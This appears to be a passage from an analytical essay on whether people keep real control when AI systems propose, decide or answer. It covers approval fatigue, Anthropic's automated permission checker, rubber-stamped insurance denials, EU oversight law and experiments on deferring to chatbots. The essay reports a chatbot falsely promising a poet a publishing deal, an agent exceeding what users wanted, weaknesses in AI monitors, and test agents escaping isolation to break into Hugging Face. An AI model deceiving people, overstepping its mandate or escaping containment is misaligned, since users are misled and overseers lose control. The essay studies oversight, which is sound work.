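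Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that people can fail to make a decision their own without feeling any pressure. Ji draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. People opt when they confront a life-changing decision and take it up as their own, and they drift when circumstances or procedures carry them into it. When an AI system offers ranked options and leaves the last step to the person, the person can appear to opt while actually drifting. Ji calls this the illusion of opting and points out that it can occur even when people have plenty of options.

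Ji's main example is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

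The story is mostly about false information, so it is a better example of a failure of understanding than of a failure of ownership. The guard already wrote poems and may well have wanted to publish them before the chatbot encouraged him. Ji makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how often people drift in this way.

### The kindly master

Control requires influence that has a direction. In *Democratic control*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2013) argues that people control a state only if they influence it and push it in a direction they find acceptable. A passenger who screams at a taxi driver influences his driving, but she may not get where she wants to go. Pettit also requires the influence to be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious, which roughly means that each citizen has a share in it, that it does not depend on anyone's goodwill, and that it works.

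The republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, is centrally concerned with whether people's influence depends on someone else's goodwill. Republicans hold that people are unfree in a choice if someone else can interfere with it at will, even if that person never does. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. Pettit, who belongs to this tradition, gives the Roman example of a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). The slave can do so only as long as the master allows it. In Pettit's view this is still domination, because the master has standby control and ultimately decides what the slave can do.

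Domination does not depend on how anyone feels. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, notes that a person who learns only afterwards that someone had the power to dominate them was still unfree at the time. The dominator, however, must know about the power, since nobody can use a power at will without knowing they have it.

A company that runs an AI system fits this description easily. Pettit counts organisations as agents, and the company knows that it can alter the system's answers or shut the system down. Its customers may get exactly what they ask for, but only while the company is willing. It is less clear whether an AI system could itself be a master, because it would have to be an agent that knew of its own power.

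Such power is less threatening when people can leave. The philosopher Niko Kolodny disagrees with Pettit about much else, but he also thinks an inequality of power is less objectionable when the weaker party can easily escape it. An AI company is less of a threat to a customer who can switch to a rival product in an afternoon than to a firm that has built ten years of records around one system.

### Formal and real authority

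A person can keep the right to decide and still have little influence on what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give an economic model of how this happens. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective influence over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but the directors may defer to the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole follow the sociologist Max Weber, who observed that officials can exert substantial control over a bureaucracy without owning any of it. They argue that subordinates gain real authority mainly because they know things their superiors don't.

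In the model, a principal, such as a chief executive, hires an agent, such as a division manager, to find a project. All the possible projects look the same to anyone who has not studied them, and some are bad enough that nobody would choose blindly. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Both can raise their chances by putting in more effort. There are three possible results:

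1. The principal knows the options. She picks the best one for her, which is worth B. This happens with probability E.
2. Only the agent knows the options. He proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because an unknown project on his recommendation is better than nothing. This happens with probability (1 − E)e.
3. Neither knows the options, and nothing happens. The probability of this is (1 − E)(1 − e).

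In a simple version of the model, the agent's favourite is also worth B to the principal with probability α, and nothing otherwise. Her expected payoff is then EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of learning.

Suppose the principal rarely studies the options (E = 0.05), the agent nearly always does (e = 0.95), and his favourite is usually also hers (α = 0.9). The agent's choice prevails in about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95), but the principal still gets 0.05B + 0.81B, or 0.86B, before costs. If she studied every case successfully, she would get B, a gain of about 0.14B. If the extra knowledge costs more than that, she does better to remain mostly uninformed.

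A better agent gives the principal less reason to learn. Knowing the options is worth (1 − αe)B to her, or about 0.15B in this example. It would be worth 0.55B if the agent knew the options only half the time. A user who stops checking an AI system as it improves may therefore be choosing sensibly, even though the system then decides more.

Her right to overrule the agent also becomes almost worthless. It matters only when they both know the options and disagree, which happens in 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.1 of cases, or about one in 210. If she gave the right away and neither of them changed how much they learned, she would lose less than half a percent of B. So the manager's right to reject the report is very weak evidence of how much she influences it.

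The principal's willingness to accept any proposal depends on Aghion and Tirole's explicit assumption that a proposal that doesn't suit her is still no worse than doing nothing. If one proposal in ten would do harm, accepting them unseen would be a mistake whenever the harm exceeded 9B (0.9B / 0.1). The harm could well be that large in a hospital or a power grid. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal who fears a harmful project can use her formal authority to demand evidence that rules it out, if she can verify the evidence.

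They also consider a principal who lets the agent start without approval and can step in later. She then intervenes only if the better alternative is worth more than the cost of reversing the project. For example, if taking a task back from an AI system would cost $50,000 in new staff and lost time, a company will put up with any decision that costs it less. Impeaching a president and taking over a company are also costly ways to restore authority. The usefulness of a right to take a task back therefore depends heavily on the cost of using it.

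The model was not designed for AI agents. One of its main arguments for leaving an agent alone is that people show more initiative when they are less likely to be overruled. An AI system doesn't need that encouragement to search through contracts, so the argument mostly doesn't apply to it. The model also assumes that the principal knows how often the agent's preferred option suits her. A user may have no idea, and can't easily find out without studying the options herself, which is the work she was trying to avoid.

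A human agent in the model has his own interests, such as perks and career prospects. An AI system may have no such interests, but the company that sells it does, and the model doesn't include a third party like the seller. The model also treats each principal's losses separately. A thousand human assistants working for a thousand managers will make many different mistakes, but if the managers all use the same AI system, they may all drop the same good supplier, and a single update could change the advice they all get.

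Finally, the model assumes that the principal's preferences are fixed. If an AI system persuaded her to like the option it favoured, α would rise and her payoff would appear to improve, even if nothing else had changed. The persuasion would count as better agreement between them.

### Six cases

The conditions are easier to judge when applied to familiar situations.

A child in the passenger seat who turns a toy steering wheel left just as the car goes left may happily believe they are driving, but they have no control because what they want doesn't affect the route. A reader quoted by MindBlog compares AI users to a child at the wheel whose real mechanics remain out of reach. This comparison suits users who don't understand the system, but it goes too far if it implies that their instructions change nothing, since someone who asks a chatbot for a shorter letter usually gets one.

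A taxi passenger doesn't touch the wheel and probably doesn't feel that she is steering. But she names the destination, can see if the driver takes a wrong turn, and can get out at the next traffic light, so she controls where she ends up. She has little control over whether the driver crashes.

Someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and forgets about it. If she had chosen 18, the room would be cooler. She knows what the number means, would notice if the room became cold, and can switch the heating off. She meets all five conditions for control of the temperature even though the device makes every adjustment, so handing over many small decisions doesn't have to reduce control.

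A constitutional monarch signs laws and may understand them well. But by convention the monarch signs whatever parliament passes, so the laws would be the same if the monarch disagreed with them. An experienced monarch presumably knows that the authority to sign laws is only formal.

A government minister depends on officials who know far more than she does and write her list of options. She has control if they would have drawn up a different plan for a minister with different aims, and if she can question them, get outside advice and reverse a policy that fails. If every option on the list leads to the same policy, she is more like the monarch, although she may feel just as much in charge.

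The hardest case is a person who always obeys an adviser who knows what she wants and is never wrong about how to get it. If she wanted something else, the advice would change, so the outcome does depend on her wishes. But she doesn't know the alternatives and couldn't tell if the advice got worse. After enough years, she may also be unable to manage without it. She probably feels in control, since everything turns out as she hoped.

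| | Has actual control | Lacks actual control |
|---|---|---|
| Feels in control | Minister who can question her officials and reverse a policy | Child with a toy steering wheel; person who always obeys a flawless adviser |
| Does not feel in control | Taxi passenger; thermostat's owner | Constitutional monarch |

The grid relies on guesses about how most people would feel, and the passenger's place in it applies only to her control over the destination. The supplier manager belongs in two cells because she feels in control of the whole report, but she controls its topic and not the choice of suppliers.

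### Whether people who get what they want need control

The person with the flawless adviser can reply to anyone who says she lacks control that she gets everything she wants, and that checking the advice would take time and improve nothing. The principal who collects 0.86B while remaining uninformed could say much the same, as could most people who have relied on a good plumber. It is hard to see what any of them are missing if the results are good.

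Republican philosophers reply that getting what one wants is a poor measure of freedom. Thomas Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them from doing what they want to do. On Pettit's account, Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free just by learning to like prison. Likewise, if control meant getting what one wants, an AI system could give people more control by persuading them to want whatever it was already going to provide.

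This shows that satisfaction and control are different, but not that someone whose wishes are her own is missing anything. Pettit has a further argument that she could be missing something. Berlin compared freedom to having open doors, including doors that a person doesn't intend to use. Pettit adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut them at will, because the person then gets through only with the doorkeeper's permission. An adviser whose advice nobody can check has a similar power, because misrepresenting an option counts as interference and the adviser could do it at any time.

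Kolodny objects that this treats a mere possibility as a grievance. If it is enough that someone could interfere, he argues, then everyone is always unfree, since a large enough group could gang up on anybody. Pettit answers that having power over someone is different from possibly coming to have it. An employer who can fire a worker for speaking out has that power now, while a crowd of strangers would first have to combine into an agent that could use it. Pettit also asks only for enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

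Pettit's answer works well against Kolodny, but it supports the objection to a flawless adviser only if some agent has power over the person being advised. If the adviser were a machine with no awareness of its power, and nobody could alter it, no one would dominate the person who obeyed it. The republican objection would then not apply, and the case for control would have to rest on what could go wrong.

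The risk of harm often justifies keeping some control. Suppose that in Aghion and Tirole's model α falls from 0.9 to 0.3 because the agent's interests have changed, and the principal doesn't notice. Her payoff before costs falls from 0.86B to 0.32B. Had she still been able to check some proposals, she might have noticed early and started studying the options again. Keeping that ability is a kind of insurance, and it isn't worthwhile for everything. A hospital that lets an AI system set drug doses plainly needs it, but few people need it for a playlist.

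A person can know that an adviser is flawless only if she compares its advice with something other than its own assurances and would notice if the two disagreed. This takes some understanding and some ability to detect errors. The objection that she can do without these is hardest to answer when the adviser is flawless and she knows it, but even then she needs some of both.

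## Approving what a machine proposes

When a machine's proposals need a person's approval, the person can stop only the errors they notice, and people who approve many proposals in a row tend to miss a lot of them. A veto may therefore not be enough to meet the intervention condition, even though nothing happens until the person agrees.

### Why review gets worse

Suppose an AI system proposes 2,000 payments a day, of which one in 200 is wrong, and a clerk has to approve each one. If she approves everything unread, she will be right 99.5% of the time, and she may not hear about the ten bad payments for months, if at all. Investigating a payment takes time immediately and nearly always shows that the payment was fine, so she learns from experience to stop checking.

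People are also bad at spotting things that rarely occur. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

The proposal itself also sways the reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to below 50%. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more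 likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. People whose job is to approve proposals nearly always see the proposal before they have formed a view.

The volume of payments also limits how carefully the clerk can check them. With 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day, the clerk has 14.4 seconds for each, without breaks. If a proper check takes three minutes, one day's payments need 100 hours of checking, which would take more than twelve clerks. If the system doubles its output and nobody hires a second clerk, the time per payment drops to 7.2 seconds.

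Even a clerk with plenty of time needs something to compare a payment with, but her screen may show only a name, an amount and a one-line reason that the system wrote. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who treat an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Reviewers also increasingly use AI in the review itself. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers surveyed had used it to understand proposed code changes or to guide their review. This may help them find the risky lines in a long change, but a reviewer who reads only the AI's explanation has not checked the code itself.

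Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the systems may learn to sound confident.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge the pages it finds, while someone supervising an agent has to follow a plan as it unfolds and approve its steps. Supervising an agent is probably harder, but nobody has yet had many years of practice at it.

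### Permission prompts

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

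A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve, which is more telling because it shows they read some of what they saw. But plans are rarer than permission prompts and concern what the user wants done. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without noticing any danger.

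To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker, an AI model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

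| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the checker missed, well below their overall rate, so they did not make up for its particular weaknesses.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

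The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own files to lose. Real users might take more care, although the testers did know they were being evaluated. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits commercially when fewer interruptions let the agent do more work. It published the results in a post announcing that the checker would become the default for most individual and team plans. The gap between 143 and 937 is too large for these problems to explain easily, but an independent repetition would be much stronger evidence than the company's own figures.

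Many users were already avoiding permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and about half of active command-line users had created rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. For these users, the realistic alternative to an automated checker was often no check.

### When the machine is the better checker

If the study is roughly right, handing over the checking makes people safer. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, the testers would have let 864 through and the checker 110. An agent would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the checker to let through as many as the testers would.

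Anthropic reports a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users could choose their own mode and the flagged sessions may not be typical.

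Users approve fewer actions themselves as the checker takes over, but they give up very little, because their approval is a poor safeguard that stops only about one in seven dangerous commands. Anthropic also lets them add rules about what must never run. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. A user who sets sensible limits and reads the results can have about as much control as the owner of a thermostat.

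The checker lacks knowledge of what the user meant. In a test described in Anthropic's earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the shared record of them. A machine can thus be better than a person at identifying a destructive command but worse at judging whether that person wants it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

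The user also loses some information. Even a person who skims permission prompts gets a rough idea of what the agent is doing, and may notice if it spends an hour on the wrong task. The user can't easily tell how much the checker lets through, because nothing flags its mistakes. The same company makes the agent and the checker, and the version in the earlier post ran on a Claude model, so the two may miss the same problems.

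Handing over individual commands still seems worthwhile for most users, but they would lose much more by handing over plans, because users objected to plans most often and their own wishes matter most there.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

A company can lose control of review even if its reviewers work as hard as ever. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) each engineer got merged per month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this rise, since the paper's main estimate is that it raised a developer's output by 46%.

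The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

People still reviewed at least as many pull requests as before. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, and approved about twice as many as before without comment. Given the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written comment rose by roughly two thirds (0.21 × 3.1 / 0.39). But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11). The company kept up by letting much more code through without human review, and late in the study it began having AI review and automatically approve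 some changes.

So far, this doesn't seem to have done obvious damage. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-written code. Perhaps much of the human review was never necessary, or the automated reviewers did it well enough. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss outages, many defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. Counts of reversals also miss mistakes that nobody notices, and fewer people were reading the code. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may see smaller changes.

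Open-source projects show a milder pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. The review rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation.

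### Signing 300,000 denials

A required approval can involve very little review. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a process called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna, in which software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that justify it. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor. According to internal documents, the company's doctors used PxDx to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

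One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Even working on nothing else for 21 eight-hour days, the doctor would have had about ten seconds per claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied to ProPublica that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The company said it applied the process to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after patients had been treated. It also said that it paid the vast majority of these claims automatically, and that the denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. These points make the harm look smaller, but they don't explain what the doctors were checking.

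Cigna made the important decisions before any doctor saw a claim. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it went ahead. Whoever at Cigna made that choice had far more control over which claims were paid than the doctors who later signed the denials, who had almost none.

Cigna could not count on patients to correct the mistakes either. It estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. One patient who did, himself a doctor, needed seven months to get an independent reviewer to rule that his $350 blood test had been justified.

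Patients sued Cigna, accusing it of denying claims en masse "without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that the judge rejected the company's view that an algorithm could decide as long as a director "pushes the button". He also dismissed some of the legal claims and accepted that three plaintiffs had not had their insurance claims denied through PxDx. The court has not ruled on whether Cigna broke the law. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows both sides still gathering evidence in August 2026, with a trial date in November 2027.

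### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act tries to make human oversight more than a formality. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. For automation bias, the article requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but awareness doesn't give a reviewer with 14.4 seconds per item any more time to check each one.

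These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but a law amending the Act came into force six days before the deadline. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A tool for comparing suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

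An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts significant decisions about people based "solely" on automated processing. A company might hope to comply by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. Baum and Laux argue that this only adds a required step to the process and doesn't make the employee an overseer, who would watch how the process behaves and have the preparation and means to step in when it goes wrong.

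If they are right, a person can approve every step without overseeing the system, and good oversight doesn't require approving any of them. A supervisor who samples 20 of the clerk's 2,000 payments and spends 20 minutes on each might learn more about the system's mistakes than the clerk does. She would catch few bad payments herself, but she could find out why they happen and halt the system. Baum and Laux accept that one person can both approve and oversee, but they warn that the roles conflict, because a person who has to keep the process moving loses some of the distance needed to judge it.

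Part of Baum and Laux's argument depends on how they define oversight. In ordinary speech, a doctor who reads every file carefully before approving it does oversee the decisions. But their practical point still holds that a count of approvals doesn't show whether the approver would have caught a mistake. Regulators will have trouble testing for that. Baum and Laux want overseers to reduce risks "substantially", and admit that it is hard to say how much is enough.

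Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer has a place in the process but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. They do not estimate how common this is. If the reporting is accurate, Cigna's doctors had the expertise and the formal authority, but not the time or the patient's file.

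### False security and misplaced blame

Ben Green disputes that weak oversight is better than none in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022). He argues that people can't reliably correct the algorithms that governments use, and that rules requiring them to do so make matters worse. The rules reassure everyone that someone is watching, so agencies can adopt flawed systems and avoid accountability for the harm.

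Whether Green is right depends on how many more flawed systems agencies adopt because the promise of human review reassures them. If review prevents 14% of the harm a flawed system would cause, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the rule reduces total harm unless it leads agencies to adopt at least 16% more such systems (1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16). Even poor review helps a little when an agency would have bought the system anyway, but Green's objection is very strong when the agency approved the purchase because of the promised review.

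People can be just as wrong about technical safeguards. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated during a test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation the following month.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails under human oversight, the person nearest to it often takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, and less of it on how automation had left them with little practice at flying the plane by hand in such conditions.

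Cigna's denial letters carried the names of individual doctors. The patient with the $350 blood test suspected that the doctor who signed his letter hadn't taken much care. He was apparently right, but he couldn't tell from the letter that the company had designed a process in which she didn't need to take much care.

Even if Elish is right, the person who signs still bears some blame. A doctor who can't read the files could refuse to sign, or at least complain, and one who signs 60,000 denials in a month must know she isn't reviewing them. But she can't fix the process by trying harder. Only the people who decide how many cases she gets, and what she sees of each, can give her a real chance of catching a mistake.

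## Accepting a machine's answers as one's own

A clerk who approves payments at least knows that checking them is her job, while most people who ask a chatbot a question have no one telling them to check the answer. If it sounds right, they carry on as if they had worked it out themselves. They may then fail the understanding condition for actual control.

### Offloading, deference and surrender

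Someone who uses a spreadsheet to add up wedding costs is offloading the arithmetic. She decided what to count and would notice if dinner for 40 guests came to $4 million. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a paper on students' use of AI in mathematics, argues that chatbots differ from such tools because they can take over the reasoning as well.

A patient who takes the tablets her cardiologist prescribes is deferring to a better judge. She couldn't have chosen the drug herself, but she knows what it is for and will go back if she feels dizzy. Her deference is justified because she has evidence that cardiologists are more reliable than she is on this kind of question.

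Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can deduct his home office from his taxes, reads "yes" and fills in the form. If he gave no thought to whether the chatbot knew his country's rules, he surrendered. An observer couldn't tell his surrender from the patient's justified deference, because both did as they were told and both may have got good advice. But the patient had reasons for her trust and some idea of what would make her withdraw it.

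### A chatbot that was secretly wrong half the time

The main evidence on surrender comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain, and predict that people will often adopt its answers with little intuition or deliberation of their own. They registered their predictions in advance and tested them in three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials.

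Participants tried to solve seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on each one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

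People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Chatbot users rated their confidence in their answers at 77 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65 for people working alone. Those whose chatbot was wrong more often were not reliably less confident. If the chatbot was right half the time, its users solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, so their accuracy rose by 5 points while their confidence rose by 12.

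The 80% figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer without it. A woman who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents is hardly deferring when a chatbot agrees with her. The figure can be roughly corrected. When the chatbot was wrong, access to it lowered people's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and they consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it did harm only when they consulted it, the bad advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of consultations (14.3 / 52.8).

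That is still a lot of damage from a chatbot that anyone could ignore. But Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from people's answers and did not observe how carefully they checked the chatbot's. Their count of surrenders therefore includes people who studied the chatbot's explanation and accepted its wrong answer, but omits people who copied a right answer without reading the puzzle.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

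In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, far more than people without the limit solved alone. They solved 12% when it was wrong. The time limit did not make people consult the chatbot more often.

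The third experiment tested whether people would take more care if they had a reason to. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% for the other participants. So people can catch more errors when they have both a motive and feedback, though the experiment combined the two and can't show which helped.

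Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI more surrendered more. People who enjoy effortful thinking and those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test surrendered less. Trust was the most consistent predictor. In the second experiment, it was the only one of the three that reliably predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

### When deferring pays

A chatbot can raise people's average accuracy even if it is wrong more often than right. In the first experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot is right with probability p, people break even when 25p = 15(1 − p), or p = 37.5%. The unrounded figures give about 36%. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, people would solve about 67% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it.

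The strongest defence of deference is that someone who insists on working everything out for herself will often make more mistakes than someone who defers. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Nobody warned their participants that the chatbot had been tampered with. If participants had found chatbots reliable in the past, it was sensible to follow this one, and some of what Shaw and Nave count as surrender may have been reasonable deference.

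People who copied every answer would be as accurate as the chatbot, so they would break even when its accuracy matched their own, about 46%. The actual break-even point was lower, partly because people rejected a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. They may also have asked for help mainly with puzzles they would have got wrong.

The break-even point rises when people do better by themselves:

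| | Solved alone | Solved when chatbot was right | Solved when chatbot was wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

A chatbot that was right 45% of the time would have helped the people with no incentive and harmed those who were trying harder. The figures for the third experiment are rough because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but they suggest that experts need a much more accurate machine than beginners do before they benefit from deferring to it.

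### Not knowing when to doubt

The calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the equation becomes 25p = 150(1 − p), and the chatbot has to be right about 86% of the time.

It also treats all questions alike. Imagine a chatbot that is right 95% of the time on four fifths of a person's questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Overall it is right 80% of the time, well above the break-even point. But on the questions it handles badly, access to it would lower the person's accuracy from 46% to about 39%. The manager's AI system could also be excellent at comparing prices but poor at judging whether a small supplier will survive the year. She would do best to trust it only for comparing prices, but to do that she needs some sign of which answers to doubt.

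A person's own confidence normally provides such a sign, since people who feel unsure tend to stop and check. But in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about equally confident in their answers whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, so their confidence did not signal when the chatbot had misled them. Confidence was still a weak sign of accuracy, as ten extra points of it went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, which would raise an even chance to about 55%.

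People also seem less willing to admit ignorance when they have an answer in front of them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the AI model used in the experiments nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

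When no money was at stake, access to AI also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Since the AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, some people must have abandoned correct answers they would have given by themselves.

Money made people with AI only slightly more willing to decline a question. In some conditions, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the second experiment, people without AI were right 33% of the time and declined 21% of the time, so they lost about 1.3 cents per question. People with AI were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, so they lost about 6.4 cents per question, when declining every question would have lost them nothing. In the third experiment, people with AI declined 8% of the time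 when reminded of the stakes before each question, up from 2%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it increasingly does in search engines, and people still rarely declined.

Giving up "I don't know" can be reasonable, as it usually is when people look something up in an encyclopedia. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested an AI system that is usually right. Several newer models they tried were often correct on most of the film questions, though all failed on the hardest. The experiments are better evidence about confidence, because people became much surer of answers that were mostly false.

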